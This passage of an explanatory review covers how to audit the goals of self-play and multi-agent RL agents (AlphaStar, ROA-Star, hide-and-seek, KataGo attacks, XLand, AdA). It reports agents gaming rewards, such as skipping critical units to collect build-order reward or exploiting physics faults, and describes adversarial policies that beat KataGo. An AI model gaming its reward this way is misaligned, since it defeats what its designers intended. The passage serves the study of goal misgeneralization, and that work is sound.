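Most of the matchmaking favours opponents that tend to beat the learner. A copy of an exploiter joins the league once the exploiter beats its targets in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit.

All twelve agents earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but they had to beat different opponents. DeepMind's October 2019 post for the public, *AlphaStar*, describes exploiters as focused on helping the main agent by exposing its flaws. The designers intended this, but they didn't reward exploiters for helping. The main agent benefited because the matchmaking program later made it play against copies of the exploiters. An auditor who expected an exploiter to behave helpfully would be looking for behavior that training never rewarded.

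Training also rewarded the main agents for resembling human players, not only for winning. In some games, the program gave them a summary of a strategy from a human game, including the first 20 buildings and units the player built. They earned extra reward for staying close to that build order, measured by how many changes would turn one list into the other, and for ending up with similar units and upgrades. Each of these extra rewards was active a quarter of the time. The agents were also penalized whenever their choices drifted from those of the human-imitating network. These additions kept the agents trying strategies that they would otherwise have abandoned early, and AlphaStar was much weaker without human data.

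An earlier version had even more varied rewards. In the league described in DeepMind's first *AlphaStar* announcement (January 2019), each agent had its own learning objective, which could change during training. One agent might have to beat a single competitor, while another had to beat many competitors and build more of a particular unit. AlphaStar played matches against two professionals and won each 5–0. DeepMind drew the agents for these matches from the league's unbeatable mixture without replacement. "AlphaStar" was therefore several agents, possibly with different objectives, and the announcement does not give the objectives of those that played.

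The October version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server and reached Grandmaster level with all three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how well it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly. They also ran tournaments within the league, counted the units that agents built, and tested the main agents against opponents trained to follow 17 hand-picked strategies that were not part of the league.

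The researchers learned a good deal about strength from these tests. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained by plain self-play had nearly the same Elo as one trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents (1,519 against 1,540). But its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent. Match results involving exploiters were highly non-transitive. The full league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles with at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone.

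None of these evaluations tested what the agents were pursuing. One possible test would have been to give a main agent a build order that loses to its opponent's strategy. An agent whose main goal is to win should abandon the build order once it has scouted the opponent, while one whose main goal is to match the human build order should keep following it and lose. AlphaStar had no build order to follow in the public games, so those games couldn't serve as this test.

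### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league and saw its exploiters get worse in the same way, but they suspected that the exploiters were searching badly. An exploiter that starts out imitating humans and can try anything is unlikely to find a plan that beats a strong agent by chance.

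The ROA-Star system gives most exploiters a particular strategy to practise. Some start from the main agent's latest network and practise a human strategy with which the main agent already wins often, to find flaws in how it handles units. Others start from the human-imitating network and practise a strategy that the main agent executes poorly, to find flaws in its plans. ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building and earn a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

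After ten days of training, both main agents played every saved agent from the two leagues. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70.2% of its games on average, but only 1% against its hardest opponent. ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. An auditor who saw only the 70.2% average could not tell that one opponent beat the rebuilt AlphaStar nearly every time.

The original AlphaStar had such opponents too. Huang and colleagues point to its published games, in which Grandmaster players beat it easily with a cannon rush, an early attack that uses defensive towers built near the enemy's base. The strategy was already known, since cannon rushes had been popular early in the January league and DeepMind's 17 test strategies included one.

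AlphaStar may have been trying to win but failed to notice the towers, or it may have learned to pursue something other than winning. Its published games favour the first explanation, because it rarely scouted. ROA-Star's results also give that explanation some support. In a five-day experiment, adding information about the opponent and a reward for scouting raised the rebuilt AlphaStar's win rate against one fixed strategy from 22% to 52%, and against three others by 6 to 10 percentage points. The improvement could have come from the extra information or from the reward, which may have changed what the agent pursued. An experiment that added only the information would help to separate the two.

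Huang and colleagues also reported a result that is closer to evidence about goals. When they rewarded agents for matching a human build order, some collected most of the reward by building the common military units on the list and leaving out the critical ones, so they did not carry out the strategy the reward was meant to teach. The researchers noticed this by comparing what the agents built with what they were supposed to build, which a win rate does not measure. They then changed the reward so that it stopped at the first mistake, and added a training signal that pushed the agent towards the missing item.

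ROA-Star then played 20 games against each of three professionals, who were encouraged to look for weaknesses. It won 10, 12 and 10 games, and its win rate fell as the professionals learned its habits.

### Hide-and-seek and unforeseen ways to win

Agents can also reveal something when they win in ways their designers did not expect. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained hiders and seekers by self-play in a simulated world of walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if any was visible, and seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither side earned any reward. Agents were never rewarded for touching an object.

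The hiders began by running away and the seekers by chasing them. After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, seekers learned to drag ramps to the forts and climb in. Within another 10 million games, hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage.

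At 380 million games, however, seekers began using the locked ramps to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the fort. This worked because an agent could push itself along even off the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. Hiders responded by locking every box before building.

The agents also learned some unwanted behaviors. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. It also reports that hiders used faults in the contact physics to remove ramps from the world, and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

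Surfing seekers and runaway hiders were doing what their reward encouraged, since a hider that has left the map behind a box is out of sight. If the designers didn't want this behavior, the fault lies in the reward or the physics, so it is misspecification, not goal misgeneralization. Misspecification also explains a variant in which seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in.

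Another variant shows that an agent's behaviour can fail to reflect a secondary reward. Hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while hidden, and each time they ate a piece, a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When they were a quarter as long, hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. They might have had no interest in food, or they might not have discovered how to build a fort that large. Giving them a large ready-made fort and watching whether they ate would help to distinguish these explanations.

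Baker and colleagues acknowledged that a team's reward can stay flat because both sides are improving, and that Elo doesn't show whether an agent has learned a new skill or improved an old one. They therefore proposed five transfer tests. On these tests, they compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with untrained networks and with agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
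|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes slide out of view and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the explorers |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
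| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as an untrained network, but slower to learn |

The last result is surprising because building shelters was the hiders' best skill. The researchers suspect that the skill was too entangled with the rest of the game for the network to reuse it. An auditor therefore can't infer a general ability from competent behaviour in one setting.

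The tests were not designed to identify goals and could not have done so. In four of them, the agent trained on a new reward, so its behaviour increasingly reflected the new task. In object counting, the researchers froze the network and trained what amounts to an activation probe on its memory. A test of goals would have placed the agents, without further training, in a situation where different goals would lead to different behaviour. For example, in a world with no seekers, a hider that wants to stay out of sight has no reason to build a fort, but a hider that has come to pursue fort-building itself might build one anyway.

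### Opponents trained to win against one agent

Exploiters in a league train against agents that keep changing. An auditor can make exploits easier to find by freezing the agent and training an opponent against it alone. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. The attackers could observe the victims' actions but not their weights, and trained for less than 3% as long as the victims had.

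In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. An attacker trained to play the blocker won 86% of the time. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over.

The researchers then hid the attacker from the runner by fixing that part of its input to a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the attacker, but it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78%. The runner could therefore still run and still headed for the line, and the sight of the attacker's body had disrupted it. An unfamiliar sight alone was not enough to disrupt the runner, since a blocker that lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

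This is a capability failure, since a runner that falls over is not doing anything skilfully. The blinded test is persuasive because it changes one input and leaves the policy unchanged. Further training against the attacker protected the runner from that attacker, but repeating the method produced a new attacker that won by physically obstructing the runner.

Go is a harder test because the victims play far better than any human. KataGo is a leading open-source Go program trained by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers that won more than 97% of games against it while it played at superhuman strength. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates its position as almost certainly won until just before it loses the stones. It lost 72% of 50 games even when it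 examined 10 million positions per move. People can learn the attack and use it without a computer's help.

KataGo would lose these games under any normal scoring rules, and its estimate of its chances of winning is badly wrong. An agent can misjudge whether its stones are safe and still have winning as its goal, so this too looks like a capability failure.

The same researchers earlier found an attack that is much harder to classify. The attacker takes a small corner of the board, scatters a few hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory, and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Human players would remove the hopeless stones and declare KataGo the winner. But the games used Tromp-Taylor rules, which are convenient for computers and count every stone left on the board as alive. The scattered stones therefore stop KataGo's territory from counting, and the attacker wins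 with the points from its corner. The attack won over 99% of games against KataGo without look-ahead search.

KataGo had trained under various rules and received the current ones as an input, so it had the information it needed to keep playing and capture its opponent's stones. Some Go players still objected that it had won by any sensible standard.

Passing early fits two explanations. The agent may be a skilful player whose goal is to win as humans count the score, which is a proxy goal in the usual sense because it agrees with winning under the actual rules in nearly every game between sensible players. Or the agent may want to win under the actual rules and have miscounted.

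Letting KataGo search ahead made the attack less successful, though in early experiments the attack still won more than half the time against a version close to superhuman strength. The search program applies the actual rules whenever it reaches the end of a game, so it supplies the intended goal and would also help a network with the wrong goal play better. The improvement therefore doesn't show that KataGo had the right goal and only needed to look more carefully.

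Comparing the network's predicted final score with its decision to pass would be more informative. If it predicts a loss under the current rules after two passes and passes anyway, miscounting cannot be the explanation. If it predicts a win, miscounting becomes much more likely. The researchers programmed KataGo not to pass while it still had useful moves, which stopped the attack but did not establish why it had been passing.

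Defending against the ring attack has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training | 91% |
| Attacker and defender trained in turn for nine rounds | 81% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer, replaced the usual one | 78% |

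Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The second defence closely resembles a league with a main agent and a main exploiter, so its failure is a reason to be cautious about DeepMind's January 2019 suggestion that league training finds the approaches "least likely to go wrong". A league can remove the weaknesses its exploiters find but leave similar ones.

### Searching for bad situations

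A hostile opponent has to lead the agent into a difficult position one move at a time, whereas a program can place it there directly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes such a program, MADRID, and applies it to TiZero, a strong self-play agent for a football video game with eleven players a side.

MADRID repeatedly takes a situation it has found, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and plays on from there. It keeps the new situation if TiZero's regret is higher. Regret is measured against the best achievable result, which nobody knows for a football match, so MADRID estimates it by comparing TiZero with reference players, such as older versions of TiZero and scripted bots. It stores the situation with the highest regret for each area of the pitch separately, so the search doesn't keep returning the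 same blunder. Other researchers use regret to choose worlds for training, but MADRID uses it only to find faults.

The search found positions from which TiZero scored own goals under no pressure, passed to offside teammates, or took a poor shot when a pass would have been better. The own goals are clearly mistakes, because no plausible objective for a football agent would favour them. The poor shots are more ambiguous, since TiZero might have misjudged its chance of scoring or might value shooting for its own sake. Moving the free teammate closer and closer to an empty net would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that wants its team to score should pass at some point, even if it overrates its own shots.

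Comparing an agent with its older versions is especially useful after self-play, because if an earlier copy handles a situation well and the final one does not, the later training is responsible. But regret alone cannot show whether that training damaged a skill or changed a goal.

### Unfamiliar partners

An agent can fail even when nobody is trying to beat it. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used self-play and population-based training to train agents on a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it, and both receive the same reward for each soup. The agents worked very well with partners like themselves and much worse with people. Agents trained alongside a model that imitated human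 players did better with people.

This weakness is harder to see in competitive games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with an unbeatable strategy can only benefit from an opponent's mistakes. But when players have to cooperate, a partner's unexpected move can hurt them both. For example, if two copies of an agent have learned always to walk clockwise round the counter, a person who walks the other way blocks both of them.

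A low score with a human partner could mean that the agent's goal is to get soup served but it cannot predict what the person will do. It could also mean that the agent learned a narrower goal, such as completing its own half of a routine, which led to soup whenever its partner was a copy of itself. To distinguish these, an auditor could have the partner stop working while leaving every ingredient within the agent's reach. An agent that has the goal of serving soup and can do both jobs should take over the partner's half, while one with the narrower goal would wait at the counter for an onion.

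In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a pool of self-play partners that included frozen copies from early and midway through training, so it had to cope with unskilled cooks as well as expert ones. The agent was still rewarded for soup, but it scored higher with people than agents trained by ordinary self-play did, and people preferred working with it. The varied partners could have taught it to predict people better, but they could also have changed its goal, because a fixed routine no longer earned much reward when half the partners did not know their part.

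## What did the tests of DeepMind's XLand agents show about their goals?

The agents that DeepMind trained in XLand received a new goal in every episode, given as a logical formula in their input. Because the formula specifies exactly what the agent should pursue, an auditor does not have to reconstruct an evolved reward, which is one difficulty of auditing agents from a population. It is still an open question whether the agents pursued the specified goal, something close to it, or that goal along with habits picked up in training.

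### A goal written as a formula

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D environment in which a program builds each world from floors and ramps at different heights and adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Up to three players see the world in first person and can carry objects. Each player has one gadget, which either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or a player for three seconds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

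The program builds goals from four relations: near (within a metre), on (touching a floor), see and hold. Applied to players, objects and floors, these give 212 statements, each either true or false at any moment. Statements joined by "and" form an option, and a goal is one or more options joined by "or". One of the paper's examples uses four statements:

- A: the agent is holding a purple sphere
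- B: the agent is near a yellow sphere
- C: the agent sees the opponent
- D: the opponent is holding the yellow sphere

The goal is (A and B) or (B and C and not D). With 1 for true and 0 for false, the reward at each step is

r = max[min(A, B), min(B, C, 1 − D)]

| Situation | A | B | C | D | First option | Second option | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries the purple sphere and sees the opponent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
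| It walks up to the yellow sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It drops the purple sphere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that satisfies the goal after 200 steps and keeps it satisfied to the end scores 700. Agents never observe their reward or the other players' goals.

Formulas also make proxy goals easy to write down. Suppose an agent has learned only to stay near the yellow sphere, which is B alone. The four statements can be true or false in 16 combinations, and B gives a different reward from the full goal in only three. In all three, the agent is beside the yellow sphere without the purple one. Stooke and colleagues use this kind of fraction, here 3/16, to measure the distance between two goals, but they do so to study how varied their games are, not to look for proxies.

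### What changed during training

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so a filter chose the tasks for each agent. For each proposed task, the program ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that acted at random. It accepted the task only if it met three conditions:

1. The agent rarely scored high.
2. The agent usually beat the random policy by some margin.
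3. The random policy did badly.

With the paper's example thresholds, the agent must never score above 450, it must beat the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten episodes, and the random policy must average less than 5. The thresholds differed between agents and evolved during training.

The second condition can have the side effect of excluding tasks that would correct a wrong goal. If the agent that only stays near the yellow sphere is given a task in which the opponent always holds that sphere, it scores 0. The random policy also scores 0, so the filter rejects the task as too hard.

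Selection within the population partly made up for this. For each game in a separate validation set, the program divided an agent's score by the best score that any mixture of known agents could guarantee. It then sorted these normalised scores and compared agents at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. An agent could replace another only if it was at least as good at all three percentiles and its total was more than 1% higher. This is a form of Pareto dominance, which means being better in some respect and worse in none. Suppose three agents have these scores:

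| Agent | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

X can replace Y. Neither X nor Z can replace the other, because Z does better than X on typical games but worse on its weakest games.

The filter did not choose the validation tasks, so an agent that scored zero on many of them was at a disadvantage. But selection could not remove a wrong goal that every agent in the population shared.

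DeepMind trained five generations of agents in this way. According to DeepMind's summary for the public, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks.

The first two generations had a different reward, called self reward-play:

reward = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

Here rₜ is the ordinary reward at step t, so the agent earned 1 whenever the goal switched from unsatisfied to satisfied or back. Suppose the goal is to be near a purple sphere. An agent that walks up to the sphere and stays for 700 steps earns 700 under the ordinary reward but 1 under self reward-play. If it instead moves in or out of range every ten steps during that time, it earns about 350 under the ordinary reward and about 70 under self reward-play.

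The purpose was to make agents explore. Agents can't observe their reward, so if they move things around they risk undoing a goal they have already reached. The ordinary reward therefore discourages them from touching anything. During these two generations, selection depended on participation, the share of tasks in which an agent earned any reward at all. The best agent of the second generation participated in 91% of test tasks, but its normalised score at the 10th percentile was only 23%.

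From the third generation on, agents trained on the ordinary reward and the program selected them by Pareto dominance. For its first 4 billion steps, each new agent also learned to imitate a teacher, the best agent of the previous generation, but only when the new agent had just received no reward. New agents therefore copied how their teacher searched for a goal, but not what it did after reaching one. The third generation's teacher had learned to search under self reward-play, so a habit of disturbing things could have passed down to the final agents.

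### What the scores measure

The test set had 11,746 tasks, none of which the agents had trained on. Each task combined one of 1,678 pairings of a world and a game with one of seven co-players. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. Stooke and colleagues found that the remaining tasks were impossible for people too. Most required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and one had a physics fault. The agent's normalised score was 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median.

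Like match results, these scores are better evidence of skill than of goals. One rewarded step out of 900 counts as "some reward", so an agent that wandered around touching things would pass many of the tasks. The percentages are measured against DeepMind's earlier agents from similar worlds, not against perfect play, so they would not reveal a wrong goal that all of these agents shared.

The researchers also built 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek, and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900 and earned some reward in 36 of the tasks.

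Two of the hand-built tasks test whether the goal input controls behaviour. The agent sees a yellow cube on its left and a black cube on its right, and then has to choose a path from which it can see neither. The goal is to reach the black cube in one task and the yellow cube in the other. The agent earned reward in both, so it wasn't just drawn to one colour. But the published list records only whether the agent ever earned reward, not how often it chose the right path first.

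In another task, the agent must keep a sphere from touching the floor at the bottom of a slope, without holding it. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward briefly while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the episode. The fourth-generation agent followed its formula literally, since a falling sphere is neither held nor on the floor. If the designers wanted the sphere to stay on the slope, the formula didn't specify that.

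### Changing the goal in the middle of an episode

In the most direct test of goals, Stooke and colleagues replaced the agent's goal formula with another during play. They used 500 test tasks with one-statement goals and co-players that never moved. The agent pursued one goal for a minute, then received a different one for the next two minutes. For comparison, the researchers ran the same agent with its memory erased at the moment of the change. The two versions scored almost the same, although the goal had never changed within an episode during training.

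This is good evidence that the agent doesn't settle on an objective early in the episode and keep pursuing it. But the network's design already makes that failure unlikely. The agent's memory receives the agent's observations but never the goal, which enters the network at a later stage. The researchers suggest that this design may explain why the agent adapts so easily. An agent whose memory did receive the goal might do worse on the same test.

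Leftover behaviour from the first goal may also have slightly hurt the agent's performance, despite the equal scores. An agent that has explored a world for a minute should find its next target faster than one that has just lost its memory. Either this agent made little use of what it had seen, or the leftover behaviour cancelled out the advantage. Comparing how long each version took to reach the new target, and which objects it visited on the way, would help to tell these explanations apart.

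Average scores also combine easy and hard changes of goal. An agent that switches from looking for a cube to looking for a pyramid only has to search for something else, while an agent standing beside a cube when its goal changes to staying away from it has to undo what it has just done. Results for contradictory goals would be more informative, but the paper does not report them separately.

### Avoiding conflict and cooperating

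The researchers saved 13 copies of the final-generation agent, one every 10 billion steps, and had each copy play every copy, including itself. This makes 169 pairings, counting each copy in each role.

In one game, the agent had to put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while its co-player had to put the yellow sphere on a grey floor. The two spheres were equally far from the agent, which could see every target floor from the start. The purple sphere's only advantage was that the co-player didn't need it. Each pairing of agent and co-player played 1,000 episodes in the same world.

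Later copies avoided conflict more often, although this did not necessarily increase their average return. Early copies, which did not avoid conflict, scored lower the better trained their opponents were. The copies had never trained against one another, so Stooke and colleagues attribute the change to the variety of tasks in training.

The formula gives the same reward for either sphere, so it cannot explain the preference on its own. One explanation is that competing for an object usually takes time, so an agent that pursues only its formula would learn to avoid competition. But the sphere without competition was always purple and the world never changed, so the later copies may have preferred purple spheres or one side of the room. Swapping the colours or removing the co-player would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report either test.

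The other game was a version of Chicken, in which each player does best by dominating a co-player who cooperates, but both get nothing if both try to dominate. An agent could cooperate by satisfying an option that required its co-player to see a yellow pyramid. It could dominate by satisfying either of two options that required the agent itself to see the pyramid while its co-player did not. Each option also included conditions on other objects. Because the reward at any step was at most 1, the second dominating option stood in for the higher payoff. Each pairing played one episode in each of 1,000 worlds.

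Agents playing against a copy of themselves cooperated more as training went on, but they dominated more against much earlier copies. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder with a weak player because it needs two capable ones.

The agents' cooperation does not show that they had come to value another player's reward. An agent earned the same from a cooperative step as from a dominating one, and it could not see what its co-player was trying to do. It may have cooperated because the cooperative option was easier to satisfy when both players were skilled. DeepMind noted that such behaviours often looked accidental, even though they occurred consistently.

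### What the network represents

A module after the agent's memory combines what the agent has observed with its goal. It estimates the return from the whole goal, and the return from pursuing each option alone for the rest of the episode. The option with the highest estimate has the most influence on the agent's actions. In the soccer agents, by contrast, the value function was a separate network that played no part in choosing actions.

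In one episode, the agent's goal had three options, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. The agent could see the pyramid and the floor, and its estimate for the whole goal was closest to its estimate for the floor option. After about two and a half seconds, it saw the yellow sphere. Its estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, and it carried the pyramid to the sphere instead.

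An agent that can choose between options should do at least as well as one restricted to a single option, so the estimate for the whole goal should be at least as high as the highest estimate for any option. This was true about 90% of the time for goals with more than one option. Training explicitly encouraged this consistency, so the 90% figure mostly reflects how well that part of training worked.

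An auditor can use these estimates to tell which part of the formula an agent is likely to pursue next. They can't help the auditor find a goal outside the formula, because the module estimates returns only for the formula and its options. It would give no separate estimate for a habit of collecting purple spheres, for example.

The researchers also looked for information in the network's internal activity. They recorded the activity in 180,000 game situations and fitted a map of 900 points to it, so that similar patterns fell on the same or neighbouring points. They counted a fact, such as "the agent is holding an object", as present if the activity's position on the map predicted whether the fact was true with at least 80% accuracy. This figure was the average of the accuracy when the fact was true and the accuracy when it was false. The researchers fitted the map without specifying which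 facts they would look for, unlike with a standard activation probe.

The agent's internal activations clearly encoded whether it was in a rewarding state. The agent never observes its reward, so it must work this out from what it sees and from its goal. The activations did not encode the truth of every statement in the goal, including those in options the agent might not be pursuing. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly attends to the option it is following.

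The first result may just reflect the training setup. During training, the network also learned to predict whether each statement in its goal was true, and the reward is a simple function of those statements, so it would be surprising if the network did not represent the reward at all. As with the capture-the-flag probes, the result does not show whether the agent acts on this information.

One hand-built puzzle suggests that the agent was pursuing the goal it was given. It had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other, which means putting the three in a row with purple in the middle. It started with the cubes too close together, moved them around repeatedly, and looked them over between attempts. After about 50 seconds it came across a correct arrangement, looked at it, and stopped. An agent whose goal was just to move cubes would have had no reason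 to stop, though a single episode is weak evidence.

### The tasks it failed

The agent never earned reward in six of the 42 hand-built tasks.

| Task | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that it can see but cannot walk straight to |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead a co-player that follows it onto a particular floor |
| Make Follow Hard | The same, with a smaller and higher floor |
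| Sheep Herder | Make the other player stand near certain objects |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a target on a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object on the far side of a wide gap |

In the gap tasks, the agent had to reach an object by building a ramp across a chasm with no way out. It fell in and got trapped, though it earned some reward when the gap was narrower. The program that generates the training worlds never produces inescapable chasms, and Stooke and colleagues take the failure to mean that agents assume they can't get trapped. This looks like a capability failure, since the agent was presumably trying to reach the object and was wrong about what would happen if it fell.

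The tasks in which the co-player was programmed to follow the agent are harder to classify. The agent only had to walk onto the right floor and wait, but it never did. It could not see the co-player's goal, so it would have had to discover by experiment that the co-player would follow it.

The task filter probably explains this. Most goals of putting a co-player on a particular floor are impossible, because the co-player has no reason to go there. An agent pursuing one does no better than the random policy, so the filter would reject nearly all of these tasks, and the agent would rarely have learned what to do with such a goal.

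The researchers then trained the agent on Make Follow Easy for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes and equaled 0.05% of its earlier training. It learned to reliably lead the co-player to the floor. Across the hand-built tasks they tried, the same amount of extra training raised the agent's average score from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. New agents trained for only 100 million steps reached 9%.

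The agent therefore passes Shah and colleagues' further-training test of capability. Determining whether its failure was goal misgeneralization would require knowing what it did during the failed episodes. If it kept looking for objects to carry, or chased the co-player, it may have been treating the goal as a more familiar one. If it wandered aimlessly, it probably could not act on the formula.

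In Find Cube With Teaser, the agent failed to reach a cube that it could see but not walk straight to, yet it earned reward in a similar task where the target was a floor. It may have been unable to find the way round. Or it may have learned to head straight for any object it needs as soon as it sees one, which usually works in training but fails here. Putting the cube out of sight without changing the route would help to distinguish these explanations.

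### Do the agents pursue only the formula?

Several results fit the view that these agents pursue only the formula they are given. They changed direction when the formula changed, switched options when a better one appeared, and stopped moving cubes when the formula was satisfied. The agent that kept dropping the sphere was also following its formula, though the formula probably didn't match what the designers intended.

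Other results suggest that the agents have habits that no formula rewards. In one hand-built world, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp led to. It walked around looking for a way up, then began throwing objects about. A slab happened to land against the edge of the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place and climbed up. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or may have a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do.

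The researchers describe two further habits. Whatever their own goal is, agents seek out other players to see what they are doing. An agent also uses the tagging gadget on a player holding an object that matters to its goal, whatever that player intends to do with the object.

A similar habit may explain how the final agent played a version of rock-paper-scissors with spheres. Its co-player always held the yellow sphere, so the agent could have earned reward by holding the purple one. Instead, it stole the yellow sphere and tried to keep it, which meant fighting over it. This also earned reward, because the agent is rewarded for holding yellow when the co-player holds neither yellow nor purple.

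None of these habits proves that the agents have a second goal. Throwing objects is a reasonable last resort for an agent whose only goal is to reach the pyramid, and it may well have earned reward across millions of tasks. An agent that throws objects only when this helps to satisfy its formula is still pursuing the formula, but the formula doesn't explain the behaviour of an agent that keeps throwing them when this lowers its reward.

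A small change to an existing task, Stay Where You Spawn, could have tested this. In that task, the agent earns reward for staying in its starting position. The final agent earned some reward, which was almost guaranteed because it starts in the right place, but the published list does not include its score. An auditor could surround the agent with loose objects and another player and count how many of the 900 steps it stayed put. An agent that pursues only its formula should score close to 900, while one with a strong habit of moving things or following other players would wander off.

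Another test would use a formula that is always true, such as "see a purple sphere or do not see a purple sphere". Every behaviour then earns full reward, so the formula gives the agent no reason to prefer one. If the agent still consistently throws objects or follows its co-player, that comes from something else in its training. However, some of its behaviour might reflect confusion about an unfamiliar input. The agent would never have trained on such a formula, because the task filter rejects goals that a random policy always satisfies.

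If agents trained without self reward-play throw fewer objects when they are stuck, the habit probably comes from this early reward. The researchers trained such agents to measure how much self reward-play helped, but they report only the agents' participation, not how they behaved. The final agent's high scores rule out a strong tendency to keep undoing its own goal, but a weaker one could remain, as early preferences did in Brown and Young's maze agents.

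An auditor should also test whether an agent pursues only part of its goal formula, like the agent that only stays near the yellow sphere. A program could take each goal, delete one statement, and build worlds in which the shortened goal and the full one reward different behaviour. XLand was well suited to this because programs generated all its worlds and goals. Stooke and colleagues report no test of this kind.

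### What AdA's tests added

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to discover the rules of its world as well as reach its goal. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added production rules to XLand. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come near each other. Some of these rules are hidden from the player. Goals became simpler, each a single statement or its negation. AdA makes several attempts, called trials, at the same task and remembers the earlier ones.

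In one hand-built task, the goal is to hold a black cube, which the agent must first create by bringing the right pair of objects together. If it brings the wrong pair together, both objects are destroyed. AdA tries combinations in its early trials and, once it has found the right one, repeats it more efficiently.

AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of 1,000 new tasks when it had one trial, and on 72% when it had 13. A score of 1 is roughly what the agent achieves after further training on the test tasks. On 30 hand-built tasks, AdA took about as many trials to improve as a group of 100 people did. Unlike the earlier agents, it had some experience of mistakes it could not undo, because its training included dead ends, where a wrong move could make the goal unreachable.

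The hand-built task "Push, Don't Lift" comes close to testing whether an agent lifts objects out of habit. Nearly all training tasks involve lifting objects, but here hidden rules destroy any object the agent lifts, so it has to push the cubes with its body. An agent that keeps lifting objects after seeing several vanish may have a habit that overrides its goal, or it may not have worked out that it could push them. The researchers scored this task by reward, as they did the others, so a low score would not distinguish between these explanations.

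Bauer and colleagues also trained a version of AdA on tasks for two players. Two copies working together did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random, and they learned to divide the work. Both players always had the same goal, so these tasks cannot show what AdA would do if its partner's interests differed from its own, as in Chicken.

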